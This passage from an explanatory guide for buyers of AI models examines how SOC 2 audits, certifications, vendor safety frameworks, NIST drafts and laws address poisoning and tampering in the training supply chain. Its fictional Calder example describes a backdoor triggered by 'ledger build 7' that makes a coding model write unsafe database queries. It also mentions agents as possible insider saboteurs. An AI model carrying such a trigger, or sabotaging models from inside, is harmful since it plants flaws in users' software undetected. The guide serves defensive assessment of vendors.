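| CC1.4 | Competent staff | Checking the background and skills of contractors who write or rate examples |
| CC3.2 | Risk assessment | Listing datasets and weights as important assets, and poisoning as a threat to them |
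| CC6.1–CC6.3 | Access | Limiting who can change training data and checkpoints, and cancelling old credentials |
| CC8.1 | Change management | Requiring approval for changes to training code or to the rules that route requests |
| CC9.2 | Vendors and partners | Checking data suppliers, labelling firms and cloud companies |

Some of the points of focus closely match the attacks in earlier sections. Under CC3.2, the AICPA suggests considering malicious acts and threats from vendors. Elsewhere it lists suppliers of "critical raw materials or components" as sources of risk, a description that fits a firm that sells training data. Wolf & Company stresses a 2022 point under which nobody can approve or test their own changes. LiteLLM's uploads to PyPI lacked that safeguard.

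A vendor could meet the existing SOC 2 criteria with demanding controls on training, or with controls that have nothing to do with training.

### A clean report with a poisoned model

Suppose a fictional vendor, Calder AI, sends a buyer its Type 2 report. The report covers security and confidentiality from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the auditor's opinion is clean. The buyer plans to use Calder 3, a coding model released in September 2026.

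In July 2026, an intruder at the contractor that writes Calder's coding examples added several hundred "ledger build 7" files to a batch before delivery. Calder 3 now writes an unsafe database query whenever the phrase appears in its input. Everything in Calder's SOC 2 report is still accurate, and from a few passages a careful reader could work out most of the reasons it doesn't reveal the compromise.

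A buyer can first check the period the report covers, which appears in the auditor's opinion. The period in Calder's report ended before the intruder acted and before Calder 3 existed. Vendors often cover the months since with a "bridge letter", in which management states that the controls haven't changed significantly, but no auditor has tested that statement.

Waiting for next year's report may not solve the problem. If its period begins after training ended, the auditor will have tested the controls around the finished model, not those in place when Calder made it. The buyer needs a report that covers the months of training, and for some models no single report covers enough time. Anthropic's crawler collected data for Claude Opus 5 over more than two years, while a Type 2 report typically covers a year or less.

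The next passage is the system boundary, near the start of management's description. Calder's management writes that the system consists of "the Calder API, the customer console and supporting databases". A page later, it adds that research and model development environments are out of scope. If a vendor leaves out that second statement, the reader has to notice that the training cluster, datasets and checkpoint store are missing from the list.

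Calder may have an innocent reason for this exclusion. The report covers the service that customers use, and Calder trains its models on separate machines that may never hold customer data. But an engineer then copies the weights to the serving system, which the report does cover. The auditor can confirm that somebody approved the copy, but the backdoor is already in the file by then.

Management's description also lists subservice organisations, the suppliers whose controls Calder needs to meet its commitments. Calder lists one, a cloud company, and reports it by the "carve-out" method, so the auditor didn't test the cloud company's controls, and the description only sets out what Calder assumes the company does. The alternative, the "inclusive" method, would have covered the supplier's controls in the same examination. The buyer can ask for the cloud company's own SOC 2 report and check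 that it covers the services and dates Calder relied on.

The contractor that delivered the poisoned files isn't on the list. Calder has promised its customers nothing about training data, so it can treat the contractor as an ordinary supplier. The volunteers who maintain Calder's open-source packages aren't listed either, and they probably have no contract with Calder. A buyer who asks only which suppliers Calder carved out would miss both. Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023) advises vendors to disclose significant risks and the involvement of third parties.

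The controls appear in a long table towards the back, next to the criteria they are supposed to meet. Three of Calder's look reassuring:

- Calder encrypts model files in storage. This protects them from a thief who takes the disks, but anyone with a suitable account can still change them.
- A second engineer approves every change to production software. Datasets aren't production software, so nobody has to approve changes to them.
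- The security team reviews major suppliers once a year. The contractor passed by sending its own SOC 2 report, which says as little about its coding examples as Calder's does about Calder 3.

Vague wording makes such gaps harder to see. EY warns that auditors are becoming less tolerant of broad descriptions, such as a statement that a company fixes vulnerabilities "based on risk". The statement "Calder protects the integrity of its models" would be similarly vague, because a reader can't tell who does what or how often.

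The report lists the auditor's test beside each control. For software changes, the auditor picked 25 of the year's 2,400 changes at random, found an approval for each and recorded no exceptions. A sample like this is likely to reveal that engineers often skip approval, but unlikely to reveal a single malicious change. If engineers had skipped approval for 10% of changes, the sample would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁵), but if an intruder had made one unapproved change, the chance of picking it would have been about 1% (25 ÷ 2,400).

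The auditor also checks whether someone approved a change, but doesn't usually judge whether the approver was right. Even if Calder had included datasets in its controls, the auditor might have found a genuine approval for the poisoned batch. The auditor never tested Calder 3 itself, because a SOC 2 opinion covers controls, not how a model behaves.

Two other passages are easy to skip. One lists "complementary user entity controls", which the vendor assumes its customers will carry out. Calder's list includes reviewing generated code before using it, so finding the unsafe query is partly the buyer's job. The other passage, usually at the end, gives additional information from management that the auditor's opinion doesn't cover. If Calder describes its tests for backdoors only there, the buyer is relying solely on Calder's own account of them.

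### What a better report could test

Calder's report is narrow because of the scope and controls Calder chose. The criteria are technology-neutral, so an auditor who can check who has access to a payroll database can also check who has access to a checkpoint store. The table shows how Calder might include its training pipeline in the same examination.

| Subject | Calder's present control | A control that reaches training | What the auditor could check |
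| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Encrypt model files | Let only a few named accounts change checkpoints and training data | Permissions on several dates during the period |
| Changes | Approve changes to production software | Require a second person to approve changes to training code, datasets and routing rules | Logs of changes, matched to approvals |
| Suppliers | Review suppliers once a year | Accept a batch only if the supplier's signature matches | Records of accepted batches, and a test with an altered one |
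| Released weights | None | Make servers reject any file whose hash differs from the approved one | A test with an altered file |

An auditor can carry out most of these checks without understanding neural networks. Change logs are digital, so software could match every change to an approval, not just a sample of 25. That would greatly improve the chance of finding a single unapproved edit, provided the intruder couldn't alter the log.

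These controls would make it much harder to carry out several of the attacks in earlier sections, such as editing a released model or adding files to a stored dataset. Even Calder's existing report has some value, because such attacks often start with ordinary intrusions, and SOC 2 auditors have long tested defences against those.

The better controls still wouldn't have stopped the attack on Calder 3. The intruder changed the batch before the contractor signed it, so the signature would have been valid and a second person would probably have approved the import. The auditor would have been right to report that all four controls worked.

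Vendors may also have little reason to include their training pipelines in the audit if most customers ask only whether a clean SOC 2 report exists. Including them means paying for more testing and risking more exceptions. Buyers can give vendors a reason to widen the scope by asking about specific parts of the pipeline.

Another AICPA examination, *SOC for Supply Chain*, may suit training better. Introduced in March 2020, it covers systems that produce, manufacture or distribute products. The AICPA says the vendor's objectives can include making a product that meets its specifications, and that processing integrity covers whether production was authorised and accurate enough to achieve that. A model is a product of its training pipeline, so this examination could start with the part that Calder left out. The vendor would still choose the system and controls, and a specification such as "contains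 no backdoor" would be hard to test.

### The AICPA's 2026 drafts

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision of the criteria that deals with AI explicitly. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the draft would combine overlapping criteria, remove some that are no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. It also contains new points of focus on:

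- data poisoning and the management of training data
- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- risks from automated decisions

Naming data poisoning in the criteria is an improvement because it gives an auditor a reason to ask a vendor like Calder why it has no control for it. A buyer can ask the same question. But the new topics are points of focus, so unless the AICPA changes how those work, a vendor could still decide that one doesn't apply, or meet the criterion in some other way. Umesh's list of new topics includes neither suppliers nor the integrity of weights, although the existing criteria on vendors, access and changes can already cover both.

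The new points also wouldn't help much if training stayed outside the described system. Calder could keep the same boundary, and its auditor would then consider data poisoning only for the API and the customer console. The rules for the description therefore matter as much as the criteria for the controls. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (isaacobannon, 2026) reported on 17 November that the AICPA was also seeking comments on a proposed update to those rules. The most useful change for a buyer of AI models would be to require vendors to state plainly whether the system includes their training environment and which suppliers provide the data.

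The October draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. Buyers probably won't see many Type 2 reports under the new criteria until well into 2028.

The 2017 criteria, with their 2022 points of focus, are still in force, as Tevora (2026) said in August. Tevora also told companies not to make major changes based on speculation, since the AICPA had yet to give firm guidance. Such advice from before October is now out of date because vendors can read a specific proposal, and a buyer can reasonably ask whether a vendor plans to adopt the changes early. The AICPA is also piloting a separate certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which the next section covers.

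### When the audit itself is in doubt

Calder's auditor did the work properly, but buyers can't always count on that. Many companies now use software that collects evidence for the auditor and drafts parts of the paperwork. A Journal of Accountancy podcast (2026) credits these tools with some efficiency gains but criticises promises of "fast and easy" reports.

The AICPA is worried that some accounting firms rely on such platforms too heavily. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the danger of a firm producing identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. The AICPA considers such work "nonconforming", meaning it doesn't follow professional standards. Identical work would be especially unhelpful for an AI vendor, because a template written for ordinary business software is unlikely to mention checkpoints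 or training data.

Accounting firms have other accountants check their work, a process called peer review. The AICPA has told these reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, may compare about five examinations led by different partners. A buyer with several vendors' reports from the same auditor can make a similar comparison. Some shared wording is normal, but identical risks and tests for an AI developer and a payroll company would be a bad sign.

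The best-known dispute over report quality involves Delve, an American startup that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous writer on Substack accused Delve of misleading customers into believing they met security and privacy standards. The writer alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence, including records of board meetings and tests that never happened, and that the auditors it worked with approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied the allegations and said that it provides templates and organises information, while independent, licensed auditors issue the reports and opinions.

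Attackers compromised LiteLLM's package that same month. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had used Delve to obtain its SOC 2 report and its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. LiteLLM then said it would leave Delve and repeat the work with another compliance company and an independent auditor. The allegations against Delve don't establish that LiteLLM's report was wrong, and the attack didn't depend on the report being false.

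A sound audit might have helped if its scope had included how LiteLLM published its package. The auditor could have noticed that a code scanner had access to the publishing password, and the company might then have separated the two. But LiteLLM says that the attack didn't affect its cloud service, so an accurate report limited to that service could have remained accurate throughout. A control requiring engineers to review source code would also have passed, because the attackers never changed the code on GitHub.

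The timing would also have made the compromise hard for an audit to catch. The attackers released the malicious version of the scanner only five days before they uploaded the malicious LiteLLM packages, so an auditor whose review period ended in February would have found LiteLLM running an uncompromised version of the scanner.

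## What other certifications and vendors' security commitments cover

A vendor whose SOC 2 report leaves out training may offer other evidence, such as an AI certificate or a published promise to protect its weights. A buyer can judge each one by whether it covers the training pipeline, whether it deals with alteration as well as theft, and who checks it and how. An auditor who only confirms that a policy exists learns much less than one who tests whether engineers follow it.

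### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI work. An outside certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate, which covers how the company is run, not any particular model.

Several of the standard's controls cover how the organisation acquires training data, checks its quality and records its provenance. Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Vendor Governance* explains that control A.10.2 requires a "clear definition of roles and responsibilities" between the organisation and outsiders such as data providers and model developers. A contract that makes a labelling firm responsible for the accuracy of its examples would help a vendor meet this control, but it wouldn't help the vendor detect that an intruder had edited a batch.

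Auditors look beyond the paperwork for evidence that staff follow the company's processes, but a vendor could keep perfect provenance records for a poisoned dataset and still deserve its certificate. The vendor also chooses the certificate's scope and which of the listed controls apply, and must justify any omitted controls in a document called the Statement of Applicability. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether those choices excluded model training.

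### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has separate guidance for "model providers", the companies that develop and train models. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) comes closer to addressing the attacks in earlier sections than the other certification material covered here. It tells auditors to confirm that "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure are within audit scope". An auditor following it at the fictional Calder AI would have noticed that the company's SOC 2 report excluded training.

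The guidelines also directly address alteration. Auditors should verify that weights and checkpoints are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment", and that the vendor's adversarial tests include poisoning. To assess suppliers, auditors should review the vendor's contracts with data providers and look for evidence that it scans its open-source components for vulnerabilities.

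Part of the audit tests what the vendor does in practice. To check secure development, for example, the auditor gets a list of every model the vendor built or changed during the period and compares it with the logs of training jobs to make sure none is missing. The auditor then checks a sample of the models for records of the tests each one should have had.

The controls are much vaguer than the guidelines. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) states the control on outside audits as "Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually." A vendor could meet this requirement every year without anyone looking at a training cluster. The instruction about training environments appears only in the auditing guidelines, whose procedures auditors may adapt. A claim to "align with the AI Controls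 Matrix" may also rest on the vendor's own answers to a questionnaire, because the Alliance accepts self-assessments as well as outside certifications.

### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST is an American organisation that certifies companies' information security. Its *AI security requirements* lists 44 requirements for AI systems, four of which concern the supply chain. An outside assessor assesses the company and submits the results to HITRUST, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

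One HITRUST requirement is that the organisation "checks the cryptographic hashes and/or digital signatures" on the models, software, datasets and agent tools it downloads. HITRUST tells assessors to examine the policy and the procedure, then test a sample where possible. The check would detect a swapped file, but not the malicious TanStack packages, which carried valid signatures, or the malicious LiteLLM releases, which came from the official registry.

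HITRUST also requires "an evaluation of the security posture of any external commercial providers" of AI components, when the organisation takes them on and routinely afterwards. This clearly covers a firm that sells training data, but probably not the volunteers who maintain an open-source package, because they aren't commercial providers. HITRUST suggests testing this requirement by sampling suppliers and confirming that the organisation evaluated each one. An assessor could therefore pass a vendor that had accepted a supplier's uninformative SOC 2 report, as Calder did.

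A buyer could easily miss that a company can "inherit" some of the results behind its certificate. HITRUST allows this for the hash requirement when the model's creator or the AI platform is responsible for the check. This is reasonable for a company that builds on someone else's model, but its certificate may then depend partly on an assessment of another company.

The second is that certification depends on an average score. According to HITRUST (2024), a vendor needs an average of at least 83 in the ai1 version of the assessment or 62 in the ai2 version. If all 44 requirements apply, a vendor that scores 85 on 43 of them and zero on checking hashes still averages 83.07 (43 × 85 ÷ 44) and reaches the ai1 threshold. The full report is much more useful than the certificate because it shows the individual scores.

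### SOC 2 plus AIUC-1

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the certification as SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1, the standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025.

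AIUC-1 involves much more testing of behaviour than the other three. According to Sensiba (2026), an accredited audit firm, the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs thousands of adversarial prompts against the agent. Schellman (2026), another accredited auditor, says AIUC repeats its tests every quarter. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its products went through more than 900 tests for problems such as made-up answers and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack the agent.

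These tests could catch some backdoors. Because AIUC examines the whole agent, it might notice one like Haryati and Zychlinski's, which leaked a secret whenever the model had a tool for running commands. But a few thousand prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger "ledger build 7". Repeating the tests every quarter would mainly reveal changes in an agent's ordinary behaviour.

A vendor can have both an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 report without an auditor having looked at its training data, because AIUC-1 examines a finished agent and the SOC 2 audit may leave out training.

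The word "independent" is also open to question. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. That argument is plausible for losses that lead to a claim, but weaker for backdoors, because a customer who never discovers the cause of a loss may never file a claim.

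Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. If a certificate doesn't name the model version, it may not apply to the version the buyer uses.

| Evidence | Does it cover the training pipeline? | Does it address alteration as well as theft? | Practice or paperwork? | Who checks it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the vendor puts model development in scope | Only indirectly, such as through records of where data came from | Mostly whether management processes exist and staff follow them | An outside certification body |
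| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Yes, in the guidelines for auditing model providers | Yes, including signed weights and tests for poisoning | Both, including logs and a sample of models | The vendor itself or an outside auditor |
| HITRUST AI security | Partly, including downloaded datasets and their suppliers | Yes, but hash checks miss files that were bad at the source | Both, with samples where possible | An outside assessor, then HITRUST |
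| SOC 2 plus AIUC-1 | Only if the vendor includes training in the SOC 2 part | SOC 2 can; AIUC-1 would find only changes that show up in its tests | Both, plus direct tests of the agent | An accounting firm and AIUC |

An outside audit that followed the Matrix's guidelines for model providers would be the most informative of the four for a buyer worried about poisoning. But even that auditor would mainly check how the vendor guards against alteration, and none of the four certifies that a model is free of backdoors.

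### RAND's five security levels

Frontier vendors also publish security commitments of their own, and several use a scale from the research organisation RAND. Its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, explores what it would take to protect a frontier model's weights from different attackers. Each level is meant to stop a more capable one:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs who spend a few days and up to about $1,000.
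- **SL2** should stop a professional hacker who spends several weeks and up to about $10,000 on an opportunistic attack.
- **SL3** should stop criminal gangs and insiders, with about ten people, several months and up to $1 million.
- **SL4** should stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million.
- **SL5** should stop the same kind of agency when the target is a top priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

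The scale makes a vendor's promise more precise, because "state-of-the-art security" could refer to any of its five levels. However, RAND designed the scale around theft, as shown by the report's subtitle, *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*. Some of the measures, such as limiting how many people can access the weights, also protect against alteration. But a vendor could meet a high level for its finished weights while leaving its fine-tuning data open to hundreds of contractors.

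*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a later guide from RAND, has a similar emphasis. It recommends keeping weights on secure servers and encrypting them, and mentions tampering as one reason, but the threats it lists beside these measures are all forms of theft or extraction.

### What frontier vendors promise

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework fits the suspicion that vendors say more about theft of model weights than about alteration. The September 2025 version ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities and refers to RAND's security levels, but its security measures are meant to prevent exfiltration, or copying the weights out of the company.

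The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a security standard called ASL-3, whose stated aim was to protect against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. Anthropic put the standard into effect in May 2025 and said that it didn't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The policy also included "lifecycle security", which was meant to keep compromised components out of model development and ensure that Anthropic used only trusted code and hardware. This control could help against a malicious package in a training job, even though the standard's stated aim was only to protect against theft.

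In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and published security goals alongside it. One was to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Such records could help Anthropic trace an unauthorised edit to a dataset, provided the intruder couldn't change them. But a goal is weaker than a commitment, and a buyer would need to know how much of this one Anthropic has achieved.

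The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a broader list of security controls for the company's more capable models, including access management, secure software development and supply-chain security. All three are relevant to training code. The framework gives much less detail on how OpenAI would detect altered training examples from a data contractor.

So the suspicion is mostly right about the vendors' stated aims, but less so about their controls. It makes sense that these frameworks emphasize theft, because they mainly address catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group stealing a model and removing the safeguards that stop it from helping with a biological weapon.

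Anthropic's 2024 policy called for independent testing of its security, and OpenAI's framework calls for regular third-party audits. Both describe planned checks, so a buyer would need the findings to learn whether the testers tried to alter a training file as well as copy the weights. Vendors also revise these documents often, so any promise a buyer relies on should come with a version and a date.

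### Two unfinished NIST documents

NIST, the US standards agency, is drafting guidance that focuses more on alteration. The first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing systems that train and run AI models. It lists poisoned datasets, malicious software packages and backdoored hardware among the threats. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that employees, contractors and administrators could sabotage models, and they count AI agents as insiders because agents can act on their own inside a company's systems.

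Some of the threats in the draft don't involve data or software suppliers. Attackers who break out of one customer's area on shared machines might manipulate another customer's weights. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which an attack on a graphics chip's memory altered a model and made it much less accurate. Faulty chips can also corrupt calculations by accident, and many defective ones pass the manufacturer's tests. An investigator who finds unexpected changes in a model's weights therefore can't assume they were deliberate.

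Several of the draft's proposals would help against an intruder who edits a dataset or swaps a checkpoint. These include using the version history of data and models to spot unusual changes, requiring a person's approval before a model goes into production, and keeping chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. The last is ambitious because, although a vendor can record which files entered a training run, nobody can reliably trace a particular behaviour of a frontier model back to a particular file.

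The draft describes supply-chain and insider threats but excludes security controls for the supply chain and for personnel, which NIST plans to cover in related work. This is a large gap for buyers concerned about suppliers. The draft also offers basic recommendations rather than requirements that an auditor could certify. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but according to a legal summary on Mondaq, earlier NIST publications ended up in federal contracts and this one could too.

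The second document, the Cyber AI Profile, is broader and at an earlier stage. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains that one of the profile's three themes is securing AI systems, including their supply chains. The profile gives organisations priorities and considerations but doesn't prescribe particular controls.

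NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft, released in December 2025 to gather comments for the first full public draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The "SI" in the new name stands for "super intelligence". The change comes from a September order by President Trump that told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", according to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. Buyers may see the document under either name. A vendor that claims to follow it is following a draft that NIST may change substantially.

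### Legal duties on developers

The European Union's AI Act creates two duties. One, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. They must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025 and is broad enough to include alteration of the model, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, describes the security risks mainly as unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft.

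Article 15 is much more specific. It requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data or the pre-trained components used in training, which it calls data poisoning and model poisoning. But it applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and puts the duty on the provider of that system. If a software company builds a hiring tool on a frontier vendor's model, that company has the explicit duty to deal with poisoning, although it can't see how the vendor trained the model. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

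California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by people inside or outside the company. "Modification" covers an intruder who edits a finished checkpoint. It is less clear that it covers one who poisons a contractor's dataset, because the developer then changes the weights itself, in an authorised training run.

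## How a buyer can assess a vendor, step by step

No audit, certificate or scan can rule out a hidden backdoor, so a buyer has to judge a vendor on partial evidence and limit the damage in case that judgement is wrong. The seven steps below build on joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published on 16 October 2025 and updated on 5 March 2026. The US National Security Agency co-signed it, as did agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

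The agencies ask organisations that build or use AI to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, keep a bill of materials, work out how they might be attacked, plan for supply-chain incidents and put security requirements in contracts. They also give a "key question" for most of the risks they describe, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" A vendor can answer that with one reassuring sentence, and although the guidance lists defences, it doesn't explain how to tell a strong answer from a weak one. Steps 3 and 4 try to explain that.

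### Step 1: Decide what a compromised model could do

The buyer should assume the model has a backdoor and something has just triggered it, then write down the worst plausible result. How bad it is depends on what the model can read and change, who checks its output, and whether the buyer could undo the harm. A model that drafts replies for staff to edit can do limited damage, but an agent that has a password and can run commands could leak the password before anyone reads its first answer.

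The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends rating each provider by how sensitive the data is and how critical the application is. Data sensitivity alone would underrate the risk from a coding model, which may never process customer records but can introduce a flaw into the program that stores them.

The buyer can use the result to decide how much of the remaining work is worthwhile. For a low-stakes use, a small company could reasonably trace the model, skip the long questionnaire and go straight to the controls in step 6.

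### Step 2: Trace whose model it is

Many organisations don't know what is in their AI products. In Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. Only 18 people completed the survey, but recent cases in the United States show how the problem arises.

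On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a developer can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. Their three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding product Cursor.

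Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. House committees found that this became public only after an outside developer identified the base model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, says Anysphere released Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed the base model later. A customer who asked at launch who made the model might have been told that Anysphere did, which would have been partly true because Anysphere trained Kimi further on code.

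One product can also contain several models. According to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*, DoorDash's internal code-review system sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Kimi K2.6. A buyer who learns the name of only one model could end up assessing one that handles a small part of the work.

The buyer should therefore ask the maker of a product:

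- Which models can answer our requests, and what decides between them?
- Which weights did each model start from, and who trained those?
- Who has fine-tuned, merged or quantized them since?
- Who runs the servers?

A maker that can't answer may be honest, but the buyer should then treat the model as one of unknown origin.

The House report is mainly about dependence on China. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about specific security risks and points out that any AI system might have problems that ordinary tests miss. That criticism is fair, so a buyer should trace an American model as carefully as a Chinese one.

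A model's country of origin can still matter, because a government may be able to compel its developer to help. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say the law requires Chinese developers to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. A hash check wouldn't reveal a backdoor that a developer planted under such an order.

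The letter also cites research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked flaws in code written by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to politically sensitive words in the prompt. The research doesn't establish that anyone planted this behaviour. A buyer can easily test for it by giving a coding model the same task with and without such words and comparing the security of the code.

Tracing models may get easier. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Such a rule wouldn't help a buyer trace models from anywhere else.

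### Step 3: Ask questions that a slogan can't answer

The buyer should read the scope of the vendor's SOC 2 report before sending any questions, because the audit may have left out training entirely. The table gives ten questions. Numbers that start with a dot refer to sub-techniques of ATLAS's supply-chain entry, AML.T0010. The other numbers refer to what an attacker does after getting in.

| Question | ATLAS entry | Strong answer | Weak answer |
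| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the training data come from? | Data (.002) | A dated list for each stage of training, including the models that generated any of the text | "We use diverse, high-quality sources" |
| Which firms write or rate examples, and how would you notice an altered batch? | Data (.002) | Named firms, a signature at each handover, and a sample that unrelated people rate again | "All contractors sign confidentiality agreements" |
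| Who can change checkpoints and released weights? | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | The number of people and automated accounts, and the date of the last review | "We encrypt our weights" |
| Who approves changes to training data and code? | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | A second person, for every change, with a log that neither of them can edit | "We follow a secure development process" |
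| How do you know that your servers run the approved weights? | Model (.003), Container Registry (.004) | Servers reject any file missing from a signed list, and a tester tried an altered file on a stated date | "We sign our models" |
| How do you control outside packages and build tools? | AI Software (.001) | Fixed versions, a minimum age for new releases, and the share of machines that have both controls | "We scan for vulnerabilities" |
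| Which outside tools can your own AI agents use? | AI Agent Tool (.005) | An approved list, with a fresh check at every update | "We use only reputable tools" |
| How do you check chips, drivers and firmware? | Hardware (.000) | Named suppliers, signed drivers and firmware, and a plain statement of what nobody checks | "Our cloud provider is certified" |
| How do you test for backdoors? | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | The methods, the model version, and how many deliberately planted backdoors they caught | "Our red team found no backdoors" |
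| What incidents have you or your suppliers had? | Any | Dates, what each stolen credential could change, and whether anyone checked those items for changes | "No customer data was affected" |

Most of the weak answers could be true and still be of little use to the buyer. For example, "Our red team found no backdoors" means little unless the buyer knows how often the same tests find deliberately planted backdoors.

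The question about incidents may be the most revealing. Public statements after the break-ins of 2026 mostly covered what the attackers took. A vendor that also checked what the attackers could have changed will have a record of that check.

### Step 4: Grade the evidence

Each answer then gets one of four grades. The table applies them to a single claim, that the vendor's servers reject altered weights.

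| Grade | What the buyer has | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assertion | A statement from the sales team | Nobody may have checked |
| Document | The written procedure, and the server's log for a day the buyer picked | The procedure may not cover every server |
| Independent test | An outside assessor's report of loading an altered file and seeing the server refuse it | The test covers one date and the systems in scope |
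| Buyer's own check | The buyer runs the model and compares the hash itself | The file may have been bad before its publisher hashed it |

The grade measures how well the evidence supports a claim, but the claim itself may not matter much. For example, a downloaded file with a matching hash earns the top grade, but the match doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned. The buyer should use the worst case from step 1 to set a minimum grade for each question, rather than combine the grades into one score, which can hide a zero. For a coding model that works on payment software, an assertion about who can change the weights probably isn't enough.

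Most answers API customers get about training will rate no higher than "document". Where an answer falls short, the buyer can ask for better evidence, add a control of its own or accept the risk. For accepted risks, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording the reasons, who signed off and what extra measures apply, then reviewing the decision on a schedule. It also helps to record whether the vendor lacks a control or has declined to discuss it, because only the first is a known weakness.

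### Step 5: Set the contract terms

The joint guidance suggests contracts with audit rights, continuity requirements and limits on using the buyer's data for training. It also calls for suppliers to report incidents on discovery. These terms need careful definitions because ordinary contract language covers leaked data much better than altered models.

An incident clause should apply whenever an intruder could have changed training data, code, weights or routing rules, even if there is no proof of a change. Otherwise, a vendor whose labelling firm had a break-in could stay silent on the grounds that no customer data leaked. The buyer might ask for a first notice within three days and, within thirty days, a report on what the vendor checked for changes.

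The vendor should also give notice before it changes the weights, their numerical precision, the filters around the model or the rules that route requests. Urgent security fixes are a fair exception if the notice follows promptly. A promise to keep a version unchanged should cover the same items. Keeping a version unchanged also preserves its faults, so the vendor must remain free to withdraw one that turns out to have a backdoor.

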